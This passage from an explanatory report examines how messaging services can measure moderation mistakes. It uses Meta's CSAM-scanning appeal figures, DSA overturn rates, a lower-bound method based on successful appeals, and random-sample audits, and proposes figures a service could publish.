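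Repeated appeals need a limit too. If reviewers wrongly grant 5% of a spammer's appeals, ten tries give the spammer a 40% chance of getting the account back. The limit suggested earlier for recipients, one appeal unless there is new information, also works here. TSPA notes that some services also automatically reject appeals from people who have abused the system. Such a block should expire, since the spammer may have been using a stolen account that its owner has since recovered.

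## Measuring whether mistakes are found and corrected

A service with human reviewers and an appeals process still needs to know how many of its mistakes they correct. Successful appeals are easy to count, but a low number could mean that the service makes few mistakes, that the people it wrongly punishes don't appeal, or that they appeal and lose.

### Meta's 1,800 restored items

Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232*, one of the yearly reports that EU law requires on CSAM scanning, covers 1 January to 31 December 2024. An item in Meta's report is an image or video that hash matching detected in a private Messenger or Instagram Direct thread that included at least one EU user. The report excludes encrypted chats. The 2023 figures in the table come from the European Commission.

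| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items Meta acted on | about 3.6 million | about 1.5 million |
| Items whose senders appealed | 254,500 (7.1%) | 76,900 (5.1%) |
| Items Meta restored | 11,600 | 1,800 |
| Overturn rate as a share of all actions | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Overturn rate as a share of appeals | 4.6% | 2.3% |

Meta gives its 2024 error rate as 0.12%. That would be correct only if Meta was right about all 1.4 million items that nobody appealed and right every time it refused an appeal. If the unappealed decisions were wrong as often as Meta found the appealed ones to be, there would be about 35,000 mistakes. That isn't a good estimate either. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, which would make the true number lower, but some may not have appealed because they didn't understand the notice or wanted nothing more to do with an accusation of child abuse.

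The share of all actions that were overturned fell by more than half between 2023 and 2024. Fewer senders appealed, and those who did were half as likely to win. Meta may have removed bad fingerprints from its list or become stricter about appeals, since either would produce these figures.

The report also counts items rather than people, so one wrong fingerprint could account for hundreds of restored copies, and one sender for dozens. Meta doesn't state whether a person or software decided the appeals. It says human reviewers audit daily samples of the detected media but doesn't give the results, which would be far better evidence of its error rate than the appeals are.

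Other companies' figures are just as hard to interpret. Microsoft reported no appeals but reversed decisions about 34 items, so an error rate based on appeals would have missed all of them. Yubo received 1,159 complaints in 2023 and restored about 50 accounts. In 2024 it received 31 complaints and restored no accounts, though the number of cases it identified fell proportionally less, from 7,720 to 4,484. The European Commission doesn't explain the drop in complaints. It concludes that nobody can learn much from these success rates until the companies disclose what the complaints were about and why they reinstated users.

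### The 30% of platform appeals that succeeded

Under the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The comparable figure for Meta is 2.3%, which is also a share of appeals. Meta's 0.12% has a different denominator, so it can't be compared directly with the 30%.

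Even those two rates are not really comparable. Meta's rate covers one company's matches with pictures that someone had already identified as illegal. The Commission's covers many platforms and all kinds of rules, and 99% of the platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. Whether a post is an insult is often debatable, so a platform can reverse that decision more easily than one about a known abuse image. The 30% also covers only decisions that were appealed, so it isn't the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong.

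The way a company counts appeals can also change the approval rate. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 appeals from users and reports a rate of 42%. The appeals it received include 865 duplicates, and without them the rate is 47%. Automattic also received 153 appeals from people whose reports it had rejected, and it approved one, or about 1%. But 144 of the 153 weren't really appeals, and the rate for the remaining nine is 11%.

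Independent dispute bodies overturned the original decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Users chose to take these disputes further, so this rate, like that of Appeals Centre Europe, can't be applied to decisions in general.

### How the example service could look six times better than it is

At the invented example service, reviewers confirm 528 flags a day, and about 100 of those decisions are wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 people affected appeal and 16 win. Another 80 appeals come from people who did break a rule, and all fail.

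The overturn rate is 16% of appeals, or 3% of all actions, but 19% of all actions were wrong. Of the 84 people who remain wrongly punished, 80 never appealed and four lost their appeals.

If the service hid its appeals page and only ten of the 100 appealed, eight might win. The overturn rate would fall to 1.5% of actions, even though the service's original decisions were no more accurate. If a clearer notice persuaded 60 to appeal and 48 won, the rate would rise to 9%, and many more people would get their accounts back. A manager whose target is a low overturn rate therefore has a reason to make appeals harder.

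### Using successful appeals as a minimum

Successful appeals can show that a service makes too many mistakes. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, treat the number of successful appeals as a lower bound on the number of wrong decisions rather than an estimate.

If a service reverses only wrong decisions on appeal, its error rate is at least the share of its decisions that it reverses. For the example service, this minimum is 16 ÷ 528, or 3%. That is far below the true rate of 19%, but it is enough to refute a claim that only 2% of decisions are wrong.

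Reversals on appeal give a minimum for the number of mistakes, even though people who appeal are not typical of everyone the service punishes. That difference is the usual objection to using appeals as evidence, and it is a good objection to using them to estimate the total. But when fewer people appeal, the minimum only falls further below the true number. A service needn't wait for the appeal deadline to pass before counting reversals, because later ones can only raise the minimum.

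The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the D decisions. If the service makes a decision in May and reverses it in June, the reversal counts towards May.
- The service counts each decision only once.
- The appeal reviewer sees the same evidence as the first reviewer and applies the same version of the rule equally strictly.
- A successful appeal means that the original decision was wrong under the service's own rules.

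Services sometimes restore an account out of goodwill or by mistake, which breaks the last assumption. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this with ε, the share of successful appeals that were not real corrections:

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

If the example service had also wrongly granted four of the 80 appeals from people who broke a rule, it would count 20 reversals. With ε at 20%, the minimum would still be 16.

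A service can compare this minimum with a target. In the paper's example, a platform that promised to be wrong no more than 3% of the time removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. It kept its promise only if at least 36.2% of those reversals were themselves mistakes. Publishing this break-even value lets readers judge how plausible that is.

These numbers are invented, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test anything on real appeals. They prove the inequality and describe a procedure for a later trial. Whether it would often detect a company missing its target is unknown.

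The assumption about evidence is a particular problem for private messages. Marta, who forwarded her husband's threat, won her appeal because she explained where it came from. The first reviewers hadn't known that, so under the paper's rules her case counts as a new decision rather than a reversal. If half of the 16 successful appeals depended on new information, the minimum would fall to 8 ÷ 528, or 1.5%. A service should record whether each successful appeal depended on new information, because reversals on the original evidence point to careless reviewers or unclear rules, while appeals like Marta's show that reviewers needed more context.

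A service can meet the target and still perform poorly. With a target of 5%, the example service would pass despite being wrong 19% of the time. It could also pass by granting fewer appeals. If its filter and both sets of reviewers misread a rule in the same way, few appeals would succeed and the minimum would stay low. Users who rarely appeal, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, get the least protection.

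The test also needs a target that the company sets in advance, without reference to its appeals. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish indicators of accuracy and explain how they calculated them, but not to commit to a target. A company may define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned. The test is then circular, because it uses appeals to check a figure that was itself calculated from appeals. The paper doesn't accuse any company of this, but Meta's 0.12% is a figure of this kind.

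### Auditing a random sample

To learn about decisions that nobody appealed, a service has to check some of them. It gives a random sample of confirmed flags, appealed or not, to auditors who took no part in the original decisions. Two auditors judge each message separately, and a third decides when they disagree. The service also mixes in some dismissed flags so that the auditors can't guess what their colleagues decided.

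The sample gives an estimate with a margin of error. For a 95% range, the margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ sample size)

If auditors check 400 of the example service's confirmed decisions and find 19% wrong, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 15% and 23%. If two people read each decision, at two minutes per reading, the audit takes about 27 hours of work in total. Halving the margin of error would require checking 1,600 decisions.

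Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar method for Facebook and Instagram. People relabel samples of the content Meta acted on, sometimes with a second reader and a third to settle disagreements. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Roughly one action in twelve was therefore wrong. The audits show that Meta can measure the accuracy of decisions nobody appealed. But they cover public content under many rules, so they don't show that Meta's 0.12% for private messages should be 8%.

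The margin of error accounts only for chance. Auditors who see no more than the first reviewers did will repeat some of their mistakes. If missing context explains half of the example service's 100 wrong decisions, these auditors will find only the other 50 and report an error rate of about 9%. After making a blind judgement, auditors should therefore read any appeal from the user and, in doubtful cases, open nearby messages. For a small part of the sample, the service could also ask the sender for an explanation, as long as this doesn't endanger a victim or an investigation.

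Averages can hide a serious problem in one class of flags. Suppose 400 of the 528 confirmed flags are for phishing, and 20 of those are mistakes. The other 128 are for threats, and 80 of those are mistakes. The overall error rate is still 19%, but most of the people punished for threats did nothing wrong. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company measures precision separately for each type of harm, multiplies it by the number of actions and adds up the results. Where it has too few samples, it uses the precision of a broader category, so the error rate for a less common language could be based mostly on English messages.

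Short faults are easy to miss too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. The example service confirms about 16,000 flags a month. If it spread its 400 audits over that month, a fault lasting one day would affect about 13 of them. The service also needs automatic alerts, for example when one fingerprint suddenly produces hundreds of matches.

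Audit results can change because the auditors or their training changed, even when the service did not. Meta attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to new training that changed how reviewers labelled the samples. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, criticises Meta's figures for early 2025 on similar grounds, because Meta had changed its rules as well as its enforcement. A service can check for such effects by giving new auditors a fixed set of old cases and comparing their answers with the earlier ones.

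Outsiders can examine the measurement method without reading private messages. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company gave an advisory group confidential details of the way it sampled, labelled and measured violations. A messaging service could do the same and also let the group choose the random numbers used to select the sample, so that managers can't skew the sample towards easy cases.

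Agarwal and colleagues found that poor decisions can't be detected by raising an alarm when there are more reversals on appeal than the audit allows, which was the first check they tried. At the example service, the audit's upper limit of 23% means about 120 wrong decisions a day. If the audit is right, the 16 reversals can't exceed that number. If the reviewers got worse, the audit would find more mistakes and its upper limit would rise too. An alarm would therefore suggest a fault in the audit or in the count of reversals, which is worth knowing but is not evidence about the reviewers.

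### Looking for violations that everyone missed

An audit must include dismissed flags to catch a groomer whom a reviewer wrongly cleared. The example service dismisses about 4,922 flags a day, of which 22 are real violations, so a random sample of 400 would contain about two. If auditors found two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of dismissals that are wrong would be 0.06% to 1.8%, or between three and 88 missed violations a day. A larger sample would narrow this range, but a second person would then read more private messages, nearly all of them harmless. It makes more sense to audit a larger share of dismissed flags for grooming and serious threats, and very few for spam.

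Messages that the filter never flagged are much harder to audit. The filter misses 50 violations among nearly 50 million unflagged messages, so auditors would have to read a million private messages, on average, to find one. Reading a sample of 400 would invade 400 people's privacy and almost certainly turn up no violations. That result would still be compatible with up to about 375,000 missed violations a day.

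Staff can check for missed violations less intrusively by sending test messages between the company's own accounts, including harmless pictures whose fingerprints they have added to the list for the test. They can also review a few messages that scored just below the threshold, where violations should be more common, but only for dangers serious enough to justify reading them. This review will still miss violations that the filter scored very low.

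Recipients' reports set a minimum for the number of missed violations, just as successful appeals do for wrong actions. Suppose recipients report 30 violations a day that the filter missed, and reviewers confirm them. Even if all 528 confirmed flags were correct, the service would have caught at most 528 of 558 violations, or 95%. The true figure is 86%. The calculation works only if the service counts every violation it acted on, including those found by other tools. It also leaves out violations that both people in a chat want to hide.

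### Signs of review in name only

A company can employ reviewers who approve whatever the software decides. Its records may show the usual signs of this, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with nearly every flag | The flags are matches with a carefully checked list | Add harmless test cases and see whether reviewers reject them |
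| Decisions take a few seconds | The cases are obvious, such as copies of the same phishing link | Compare times within one class, and see whether reviewers opened the context when they needed it |
| Many decisions give identical reasons | Many people sent the same scam, or reviewers choose from set phrases | Have an auditor compare the reasons with the messages |
| Nobody wins an appeal in some languages | Only a few people appealed | Calculate how likely this is by chance, and have a fluent speaker reread the refusals |

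Google's reviewers confirmed 1,824 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024, which does not suggest carelessness. In the example service's queue, where eleven in twelve flags are false, the same confirmation rate would mean that hardly any reviewers were reading the messages.

The number of appeals also matters when comparing languages. If 16% of appeals succeed overall, there is a 42% chance that five appeals in Estonian will all fail, even if reviewers treat Estonian speakers the same as everyone else. The chance that 20 will all fail is about 3%. For 50, it is about one in 6,000, so if that happens the service should find out whether anyone on the appeals team can read Estonian. A service that checks 40 languages with 20 appeals each should expect every appeal to fail in one or two of them by chance, so it should reread the refusals before accusing anyone.

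Several warning signs together are more worrying than any one alone. If reviewers decide threat cases in four seconds, confirm nearly every flag and never open the surrounding messages, the pattern is hard to justify. A sudden fall in successful appeals also needs an explanation, even if the company presents it as progress.

### The figures a service should publish

The table lists what the example service could publish. The daily averages and audit results continue the invented example, as does the target.

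| Figure | Example service | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, and how many a person checked | 5,450 and 5,450 | How much the software decides alone |
| Actions, and how many users could appeal | 528 and 528 | Whether anyone had no way to object |
| Appeals, and how many succeeded | 100 and 16 | Overturn rates of 16% of appeals and 3% of actions |
| Successful appeals without new information | 8 | A minimum for mistakes that reviewers could have avoided |
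| Audited error rate of confirmed flags | 19%, within about 4 points | How many users the service punishes wrongly |
| Audited error rate of dismissed flags | 0.5%, with a range of 0.06% to 1.8% | How many violations reviewers let through |
| Missed violations that recipients reported | 30 | A minimum for what the filter misses |
| Highest acceptable share of wrong actions, set in advance | 10% | Whether the service met its own standard |

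The service should also publish how long appeals take and how many reports to the police it had to correct. It should break the figures down by type of violation, action and language, and state whether software or people decided the appeals. It should count each reversal in the month of the original decision, updating old figures as appeals come in.

EU companies already have a partial model in the reporting form set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024), which was adopted under the earlier scanning rules. The form separates known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming, and has fields for how many complaints led the company to restore content or accounts. Reporting the time taken to decide complaints is optional. None of the five companies that reported for 2024 used the form, arguing that it had arrived too late.

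The form bases the error rate on human review, which is better than basing it on appeals, but it wrongly divides the number of flags that reviewers rejected by all flags, including those nobody reviewed. Suppose software flags 1.5 million items, and people check a random 10,000 and reject 100. The form's error rate would be 0.007%, although 1% of the checked flags were wrong. The form also includes the number of flags people reviewed, so readers can calculate a better estimate if the company states that it chose the sample at random.

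Very small numbers in a public report can reveal who the people are. If only two people who use a particular language lost their accounts over suspected child abuse, a separate row for that language could help neighbours or journalists identify them. The service can combine that language with others in the public report and give the regulator the full figures.
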